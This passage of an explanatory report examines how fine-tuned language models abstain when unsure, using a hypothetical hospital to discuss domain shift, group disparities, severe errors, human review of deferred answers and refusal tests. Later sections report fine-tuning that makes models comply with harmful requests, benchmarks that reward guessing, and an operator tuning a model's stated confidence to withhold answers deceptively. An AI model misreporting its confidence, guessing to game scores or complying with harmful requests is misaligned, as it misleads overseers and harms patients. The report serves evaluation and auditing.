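| Selector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

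The model's own probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold treats these answers alike, so it accepts too many wrong answers to new questions and withholds too many right answers to familiar ones.

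The selector had almost no advantage when the test contained only familiar or only new questions. A hospital that drew a separate curve for each type could therefore miss the problem, so it should also test both types together.

The selector relies partly on passage length. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%, probably because length helps the selector recognise which kind of dataset a question comes from. It could therefore fail on a new domain whose passages have a familiar length. The selector also helped more when the outside training questions resembled the test questions. Kamath and colleagues found that if developers can get labelled questions from the new domain, adding them to the model's fine-tuning data gives a better curve than using them to train a selector.

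The coverages in the table come from thresholds chosen on the test mixture itself, so they are useful for comparing curves but don't show how well a threshold set beforehand would work. A threshold set beforehand can give accuracy far below the target. For example, the model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions without abstaining, so a developer who wanted 80% accuracy and looked only at SQuAD would let it answer everything, and it would then be right on only about 60% of questions in the average mixture.

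### Tests on newer fine-tuned models

The same problem appears in newer models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to extract the names of people, organisations and places. A sentence counted as wrong if it contained any mistake. On new filings, the error rate was 34.3% at full coverage and below 2% when the model answered only the 40% of sentences it was most confident about. On financial news, abstaining lowered the error rate from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, so even a perfect ranking would include errors beyond about 5% coverage, and no usefully large set of correct answers could be isolated with any of the confidence scores.

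The best confidence score also changed between domains, so a score chosen on familiar inputs may be the wrong choice for new ones. The probability of the whole output had the highest AUROC on filings, 0.839, but its AUROC fell to 0.626 on tweets. The AUROC for the probability of the extracted names alone fell only from 0.801 to 0.721. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the whole-output score dropped more because most of the output is fixed formatting, which the model predicts with near certainty even when the names are wrong.

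In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well thresholds transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B to choose from lists of options. They then used *Learn then Test* to set thresholds for a 10% error limit, using questions like the training data and two other datasets. They ran 27 tests for each model, covering nine changed sets of inputs with three training seeds each.

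For the smaller model, thresholds on the highest option probability exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests, while thresholds on a learned score did so in only 5. Yet the two scores had almost the same average AURC on these inputs, 0.229 and 0.228. The researchers suggest that thresholds on the learned score transferred better because that score takes account of the number of options, which ranged up to 77. Part of the difference also comes from the model answering less often with the learned score, at an average coverage of 37.9%, compared with 43.4% for the highest probability. The gap was smaller for the larger model, where thresholds on the highest probability exceeded the limit in 5 tests and thresholds on the learned score in 3.

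The learned score still failed on some subjects. After a switch to MMLU's exam questions, the larger model answered 66.5% of them with an error rate of 16.0%. When sorting bank customers' messages into 77 topics, both models withheld every answer, which was safe but left people to sort all the messages.

*OmniDecisionBench* repeats the transfer test across 42 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time and setting a 5% error limit on the others. On multiple-choice tasks from one pool of 25 datasets, the five models' error rates on the left-out data ranged from 5.4% to 5.8%. On a second pool, they ranged from 6.0% to 10.9%, and on yes-or-no questions they reached 29.1%. Coverage was also much lower in the second pool, at 11% to 29% on multiple-choice tasks.

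Thresholds can also transfer fairly well. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept risk broadly near the target on another, especially when the target was low. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, abstaining still helped on financial news. The failure that Kamath and colleagues found therefore persists, but its size depends on how different the new inputs are. Saeed's and Zheng's groups fine-tuned models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much a larger fine-tuned model would lose.

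### A better average with a worse group

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups when the inputs haven't changed. In the first pool of *OmniDecisionBench*, the overall error rate was close to 5%, but it was below 2% on charts and on text in images, and 10% to 12% on knowledge and general visual questions.

Abstaining can even improve the average while making the answers for one group less reliable. Suppose the hospital tests its system on 900 questions about adults and 100 about children.

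| | Adults | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors at full coverage | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Risk at full coverage | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Answers above the threshold | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Errors above the threshold | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Risk above the threshold | 2% | 50% | 5.7% |

The threshold cuts the overall risk by more than half, but half of the answers nurses now get about children are wrong, up from 40%. The risk rose for this group because 35 of the 50 answers the system withheld were right. Dividing errors by all inputs, as Chow and AUGRC do, would hide this increase. By that measure, the error rate for children falls from 40% to 25%, because the system answers only half of the questions about them.

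Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this effect in five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. Each dataset has a shortcut that works for most examples but fails for some. In the chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may be untreated.

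Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but results for the worst group varied. On CelebA, where the models identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some coverages and fell at others. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage. But the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

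Jones and colleagues compared these results with a group-neutral reference, which keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the hospital's example, the threshold keeps 37 of 130 errors and 613 of 870 right answers. Applying those proportions to the children's questions would leave about 11 errors in 54 answers, a risk of 21%, while the actual risk is 50%. In the five datasets, the thresholds also did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group.

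### Why confident errors hurt a group

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with a quantity called the margin. A right answer's margin is its confidence score, and a wrong answer's margin is minus its confidence score. For a question with two options, the score is zero when the model thinks both equally likely. With a threshold *τ*, the system withholds every answer with a margin between −*τ* and *τ*, so

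selective accuracy = share with margin ≥ *τ* / (share with margin ≥ *τ* + share with margin ≤ −*τ*)

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At full coverage, 84% of its answers are right. Raising the threshold to 1 keeps right answers for 50% of the group and wrong answers for 2.3%, so accuracy rises to 96%. If another group has a mean of −0.25 and the same standard deviation, 40% of its answers are right at full coverage. The same threshold keeps right answers for 10.6% of that group and wrong answers for 22.7%, so accuracy falls to 32%.

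They proved that if a group's margins are symmetrically distributed and meet a shape condition that bell curves satisfy, raising the threshold always improves the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and always lowers it when it starts below. This matches the result on CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. The proof doesn't cover the children in the hospital's example, who started at 60% but lost accuracy because too many of their wrong answers had high confidence, which made their distribution asymmetric. On the X-rays and one of the photograph datasets, the worst group's margins were also skewed towards confident errors.

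The researchers then trained models to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. These models had similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, and abstaining improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. Small gaps from the group-neutral reference remained on two of the datasets.

Similar accuracy alone may not be enough, since this training also made the groups' margins more alike. The training also requires group labels for its data. Still, the result suggests that the hospital should improve the model's answers about children before relying on a threshold to filter them.

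### A separate threshold for each group

The hospital could also set a threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues tested this on science questions divided into easy, medium and hard. They used equal numbers of each to set thresholds for a 10% error limit, then tested on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1-8B in 32%. Neither model exceeded it in any trial when each difficulty level had its own threshold.

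They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials for the three models tested, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

Their full method is also meant to guarantee that every group stays within the error limit at once. It divides the failure allowance among the groups and checks each answer against the threshold for the question's most specific group. If the answer doesn't pass, the method checks it against the threshold for a broader group. With an unchanged mix of questions, this eliminated violations in 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8% for Qwen, and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The error rates were about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so the method withheld more answers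 than it needed to.

The guarantee has a gap like COIN's. The method divides the allowance among groups, but not among the 100 thresholds it tries for each group, and it uses the loosest threshold that passes. The proof therefore doesn't fully support the good results, which come from the experiments and a cautious procedure.

Such guarantees are hard to make for small groups. Salem and colleagues exclude groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, but certifying a 10% error limit takes at least 44 answers per group, with no errors, when five groups share a 5% chance of a wrong guarantee. They also tested Llama on a new dataset, setting its threshold using only labelled questions from that dataset. They could certify nothing with 25 questions, but reached 27.7% coverage with 50 and 70.4% with 500.

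The hospital must also define the groups in advance and know which group each new question belongs to. It can't apply a threshold for children if the question doesn't indicate that the patient is a child. Within each group, the limit applies only to the average error rate, so the error rate for a rare condition could still be high.

### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital should fix its model, prompt, score and threshold, then collect graded questions that differ from the calibration set in the ways it expects:

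- questions from later months at the same hospital
- questions from another hospital
- questions from a specialty that was absent from both fine-tuning and calibration
- the same questions in another language or format, if staff will ask them that way

An evaluation should test each set of questions from a new domain alone, then mixed with familiar questions in realistic proportions. If it has questions from several specialties, it can also set the threshold on all but one specialty and test on the one left out, repeating this for each specialty, as *OmniDecisionBench* does with datasets.

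For each test, the hospital should record coverage and risk at the fixed threshold and redraw the curve. If the new curve reaches the target risk at a useful coverage, the hospital can set a new threshold with new calibration questions. If it doesn't, as with the tweets, questions of that kind should go straight to a doctor.

The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results. Obvious choices are groups defined by age, sex, language or specialty, and groups for which a shortcut might fail, such as patients with an untreated condition. For each group, the hospital should report the number of questions, the risk at full coverage, the number of answers above the threshold and the errors among them.

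The number of graded questions depends on what the hospital wants to show. The 50 accepted answers about children give a 95% interval of 37% to 63% for the risk. This is enough to show that the risk is far above 5%, but not that abstaining made it worse than the original 40%. Certifying a low risk takes more. With ten groups and an overall failure allowance of 5%, each group gets 0.5%. This is the same allowance as each of the ten search steps in SGR, so each group needs as many accepted answers as SGR did. If the system answers 60% of each group's questions, certifying a 5% risk at a preset threshold takes:

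| Errors among a group's accepted answers | Graded questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 174 |
| 1 | 244 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 360 |

Finding three errors in each of ten groups would take 3,600 graded questions, or fewer if some questions count towards more than one group. If only a tenth of the hospital's questions are about children, a random sample would need about 3,600 questions to include 360 about them. Collecting extra questions about children and reporting that group separately would take fewer questions.

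Testing has to continue after a model is deployed. In experiments by Saeed and colleagues, automatic detectors usually detected a new subject within a few dozen questions. When only the frequencies of the correct answers changed, detectors that monitored confidence almost never detected the change, but one that counted the model's predictions did in at least 95% of cases. Detecting a change doesn't show how high the error rate is, however. The average error rate stayed below 10% after those frequency changes. After the switch to MMLU, the larger model's error rate exceeded 10% in 84% of simulated runs, even though the system moved to a stricter threshold when it detected a change.

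The hospital therefore needs to keep grading a random sample of the answers that pass the threshold. Suppose it grades 100 a month and investigates if ten or more are wrong. If the true risk is 5%, the hospital has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month. If the risk has risen to 15%, it has about a 94% chance of detecting the rise that month.

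## Judging whether a better curve means a safer model

Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model has passed the tests so far. At matched coverage, it makes fewer errors than the original model, the difference is too large to be luck, and the threshold works on new questions. To conclude that the hospital is now safer, its managers have to accept six premises:

1. At the coverage the hospital will use, the fine-tuned model has a lower selective risk than the original.
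2. The lower risk will continue on new questions and for each group of patients.
3. Fewer errors among the answers mean less harm from them.
4. The doctors handle the withheld questions at least as well as the model would have.
5. The model can do harm only by giving a wrong answer.
6. The people who build and run the system want it to abstain only when it is likely to be wrong.

A risk-coverage curve can establish the first premise. For that premise, lower risk can come from better answers or from better choices about when to withhold them, since both remove errors. The second premise needs separate tests on new domains and groups, and many thresholds fail those tests. The other four premises concern things the curve doesn't measure.

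### The case for trusting the model

Withholding a wrong answer prevents it from misleading anyone. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* argues that in fields such as medicine, finance and law, a mistake is much worse than passing the case to a person. On the hospital's figures, withholding answers also lowers the total loss. If each error counts as 1 and each referral as 0.2, answering all 1,000 questions in the first example gives a loss of 200, while withholding 400 answers gives 60 from errors and 80 from referrals, or 140 in total.

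Experimental evidence also suggests that seeing wrong answers makes people's decisions worse. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they saw mostly wrong AI predictions than when they worked without AI.

Defenders of selective prediction also argue that it gives hospitals control. The threshold is a single number that an inspector can read, and the hospital can log every withheld answer and grade a sample. If the hospital finds too many errors, it can raise the threshold without retraining the model.

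These are good reasons to prefer a model with a well-tested threshold to the same model without one, but they don't show that the result is safe. Zhang and colleagues, whose method gave some of the best curves in this field, warn in their ethics statement that abstention doesn't eliminate factual errors and that confidence scores may reflect biases in the model and its data. They ask readers not to take their results as "guarantees of correctness or safety".

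### Fewer errors can include more dangerous ones

Selective risk counts a misspelt drug name and a fatal dose as one error each. Suppose a model makes 100 minor errors and 10 severe ones on 1,000 questions, and a threshold then withholds 300 answers, including 80 of the minor errors and 1 of the severe ones. Selective risk falls from 11% to about 4%, but 9 of the 10 severe errors still reach users.

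| | Answering everything | Withholding 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 700 |
| Minor errors | 100 | 20 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 9 |
| Selective risk | 11% | 4.1% |
| Severe errors per answer given | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The selective risk falls by more than 60%, but each answer that staff see is now slightly more likely to contain a severe error. If nurses check fewer answers because the selective risk has improved, they will catch fewer severe errors.

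A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, not how much harm the error would do. A misplaced decimal point in a dose changes very little of an otherwise fluent answer, so the model may be as confident in the wrong answer as in a correct one.

Severe errors are hard to study because they are rare. Withholding 300 answers at random would catch three of the ten severe errors on average, but about 15% of the time it would catch one or none. The hospital therefore can't tell from this test whether its threshold is worse than chance at catching severe errors. To certify that fewer than 0.1% of the answers accepted at one preset threshold contain a severe error, it would need 2,995 accepted answers with no severe errors, which means grading about 4,300 questions at 70% coverage.

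The hospital can also set a stricter threshold for dangerous questions. If a dosing error costs 10 and a referral still costs 0.2, Chow's rule says to answer only when the model is more than 98% likely to be right, compared with 80% for a question where an error costs 1. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure called EURO that takes the stakes into account. If *u* is the probability of being right that the task demands, then

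EURO = [(1 − *u*) × right answers accepted + *u* × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − *u*) × all right answers + *u* × all wrong answers]

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. If a task requires confidence of at least 0.5, the model gives all the right answers and withholds all the wrong ones, so EURO is 1. If a higher-stakes task requires 0.9, the model withholds everything and EURO is 0.9. Expected calibration error is 25 points in both cases because it doesn't account for the stakes. But a system that never answers can still get a high EURO score, so coverage should be reported with it.

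### What happens to the withheld questions

The 300 withheld questions still need answers, and doctors make mistakes too.

| Who answers the 300 | Errors on the 700 | Errors on the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 29 | 81 | 110 |
| A doctor who errs on 15% | 29 | 45 | 74 |
| A doctor who errs on 30% | 29 | 90 | 119 |

The model errs on 27% of the withheld questions, so abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if the doctor errs on a smaller share of them. The risk-coverage curve is the same in all three rows.

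Counting severe errors makes the test harder to pass. Only one of the model's 81 errors on these questions was severe. If 1 in 11 of the doctor's 45 errors is severe, the same proportion as for all the model's errors, the doctor adds about four severe errors. The hospital then has 13 severe errors instead of 10, even though total errors have fallen from 110 to 74.

Whether the system is safer also depends on what the hospital compares it with. If its doctors would make only 10 errors on the other 700 questions, they would make 55 in total without any model. The system with 74 errors is then safer than the model answering everything, but less safe than using no model.

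### Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers often estimate the benefit of abstaining by combining a model's answers with answers that people gave earlier, without a model's help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this shortcut on the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs.

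The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 photographs for which the model had withheld its prediction, chosen so that the prediction was right on half. Participants who saw only the photograph were right 58.4% of the time, and telling them that the model had deferred to them raised this to 61.9%. Participants in these two conditions also struggled with the photographs that the model got wrong. They were right on 50.5% of those, about the same as guessing, compared with 66.3% of the photographs it got right.

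The model was right on 57.7% of all the withheld photographs. Applying the participants' two accuracy rates to that mix of right and wrong predictions gives about 60%, so human review would have improved accuracy very little. The project's regular volunteers might have done better than online participants, but an estimate based on the 96% figure would still have been far too optimistic.

The Jabbour experiment is closer to the hospital's case. In it, 259 clinicians in nine US states chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each cause needs its own treatment, so each patient required three decisions. The clinicians first chose treatments for three patients described in writing, without AI. They then did the same for six more, seeing either all of the AI's predictions or only the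 less doubtful ones, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The difference in overall accuracy, between 55% and 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do more harm than overtreating in this condition. They warn against using deferral to humans as a default safeguard, though other researchers have called it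 a "first-class safety mechanism".

They suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have relied too much on the predictions they could still see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used a clinical decision tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so it doesn't show that training would solve the problem.

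This experiment favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. As a result, only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 73% (219 of 300) in the hospital's example. On the other hand, clinicians answering a survey may take less care than they would with real patients.

In both experiments, people made fewer errors on the withheld cases than the model would have, which supports abstaining over letting the model decide alone. The message itself helped people looking at photographs, where each case needed one decision, but clinicians who received it missed more treatments than they had without AI. The hospital can't assume either result applies to its own doctors, so it has to measure their errors on withheld questions, using the message and workload they will have in practice.

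Researchers also need to test whether doctors should see the withheld answer. When Bondi's participants saw the model's wrong prediction without being told that it had deferred, their accuracy on those photographs fell to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

### Harm that a correctness curve can't show

A model can also do harm with a correct answer, such as an accurate explanation of how to poison a patient without detection. Test sets of medical questions rarely include such requests, so a model can become less likely to refuse them while its risk-coverage curve stays the same.

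Adding harmful requests to the test doesn't help if the grader checks only for correctness. Suppose the hospital adds 50 harmful requests to the 1,000 questions and counts refusals as errors. The original model refuses all 50, which gives 160 errors in 1,050, or 15.2%. After fine-tuning, the model answers 40 of them competently, so its error rate falls to 120 in 1,050, or 11.4%, and the loss of refusals is scored as an improvement.

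Testers therefore use separate refusal benchmarks, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes as sets of harmful questions that a safe model should always refuse. The largest recent comparison is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

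The kind of training data mattered a lot. The table covers the seven main models, fine-tuned three times on each dataset with low-rank adapters.

| Training data | Fine-tuned models that complied at least 10 points more often |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3 of 21 |
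| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Llama 3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on the instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59%, and full fine-tuning raised this to between 54% and 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed could be as much as 26 points apart, so the hospital has to test the exact checkpoint it plans to use.

The MedQA result is good news for a hospital that trains only on exam questions. But each run used just 1,600 examples, and a hospital that also wants its model to write letters or summarise notes would probably add instruction data. The GSM8K result also conflicts with *RefusalGuard* (2026), which reports substantial safety losses in Llama 3.1-8B after ordinary adapter training on that dataset, whereas Cao's versions of the model kept refusing. The two papers may have used different training settings or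 tests, so the hospital shouldn't treat any dataset as safe without checking.

Evidence from released medical models is mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two medical models with the general models they came from. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. *TRIDENT* (2025) found some of the lowest safety scores in models specialised for law and finance. It also found that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had trouble with subtler requests, such as those about withholding test results.

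A refusal test can also mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that automatic safety judgments become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model's replies incoherent. An incoherent reply is neither a refusal nor help in doing harm, so Cao and colleagues had their graders put incoherent text in its own category.

Cao and colleagues also looked at why refusals weakened. Before fine-tuning, they trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations at the end of the request, then applied it to all 138 fine-tuned versions. The probe's AUROC never fell below 0.998, even for a version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The models refused less often even though their activations still carried the information that a request was harmful.

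This matters for the claim that a model "knows" when it is wrong, because a model may not act on information it contains. As a partial fix, a hospital could run such a probe as a separate filter on incoming requests, since it missed at most 3% of the harmful ones in these tests. The probe did worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, so the filter would need its own tests.

### Putting harm on the risk axis

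One remedy is to replace the error count with a harm score. Let *hᵢ* be 0 for a harmless answer, 1 for a minor error and *w* for a severe one. Then:

harm per answer = (Σ *aᵢhᵢ*) / (Σ *aᵢ*)

In the example with 110 errors, setting *w* to 20 gives a harm per answer of 0.300 when the model answers everything and 0.286 when it withholds 300 answers. Withholding those answers therefore reduces harm per answer by only 5%, although it reduces selective risk by 60%. If a severe error is more than 25 times as bad as a minor one, withholding them increases harm per answer. A competent reply to a request for help with poisoning would also get a high harm score, although a correctness grader would pass it. Choosing *w* is difficult, so clinicians should agree on it before anyone sees the results.

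Another approach is to have models judge harm directly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests models as content moderators that decide whether to flag a text as harmful. The test has about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks, and roughly half the items are harmful. A wrong decision counts as an error, and the least confident decisions go to a person.

| Model | Risk at full coverage | Risk at half coverage | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
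|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.044 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.084 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.084 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.120 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.247 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.332 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Abstaining lowered the risk for every model by more than random abstention would have. At half coverage, Llama 3.1-8B made more than seven times as many errors as Qwen2.5-32B. Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B result as only indicative, because it comes from one run with mixed numerical precision.

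Even here, the risk axis doesn't show which kinds of errors the models make. The last two columns describe decisions on all items. Over 90% of Llama 3.1-8B's errors are false alarms, so it misses slightly less harmful content than Qwen2.5-32B even though its risk looks far worse. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same risk at half coverage, but Qwen2.5-7B misses more than three times as much harmful content over all items.

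Hu therefore weights the two kinds of error:

cost = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of items that are harmful, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the six models, 0.12, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest, at 0.22. A hospital that wants a moderator to screen requests or replies needs values for *π* and *λ* before it compares curves.

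### Incentives to guess and to withhold

Developers train models to do well on the tests that buyers look at. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model scores higher by guessing whenever it is unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a hospital choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

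They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can adjust how often it abstains to the penalty for an error. They tested this on four leading models from 2025 with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer would have reason to leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3 or 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

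A buyer who looks only at selective accuracy creates the opposite incentive, because a developer can raise it by having the model answer only easy questions. The hospital can avoid both problems by publishing its own scoring rule.

An operator can also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. Suppose an insurer runs the hospital's system and wants fewer people to get an expensive treatment. It fine-tunes the model to report a confidence of 0.55 on all 100 questions about that treatment, although the model gets 90 of them right. With a threshold of 0.8, all of those questions go to a doctor, and the patients wait. The answers that staff do see are as accurate as before, so the selective risk doesn't reveal the manipulation.

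A calibration audit can catch this, because answers with a stated confidence of 0.55 turn out to be right 90% of the time. The audit needs to include questions about the affected treatment, since questions on other subjects would not reveal the problem. The auditor also needs to know that the audited model is the one in use. Rabanser's defence uses cryptographic proofs that let the operator show this without revealing the model.

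### The evidence a reviewer should require

Before accepting that the fine-tuned model is safer, a reviewer should ask the hospital or its supplier for:

1. The risk-coverage curves before and after fine-tuning, on the same questions and with the same grader, with counts and intervals at the coverage the hospital will use.
2. The error rate at the preset threshold on new questions, at another site and for each group of patients, with an upper bound for each.
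3. The number of severe errors among both the given and the withheld answers, on a severity scale that clinicians fixed in advance.
4. The doctors' error rate on the withheld questions, measured with the real message and workload, with missed and unneeded treatments counted separately.
5. The total errors and severe errors of the whole arrangement, compared with the original model and with doctors working alone.
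6. The results of refusal tests on the exact checkpoint before and after fine-tuning, with incoherent replies counted separately, along with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
7. The share of withheld answers that were right, by subject and patient group, so that unnecessary or deliberate withholding shows up.
8. The scoring rule that the developers used to train and select the model, including what it gave for an abstention.
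9. A commitment to repeat these tests after any change to the model, prompt, score or threshold.
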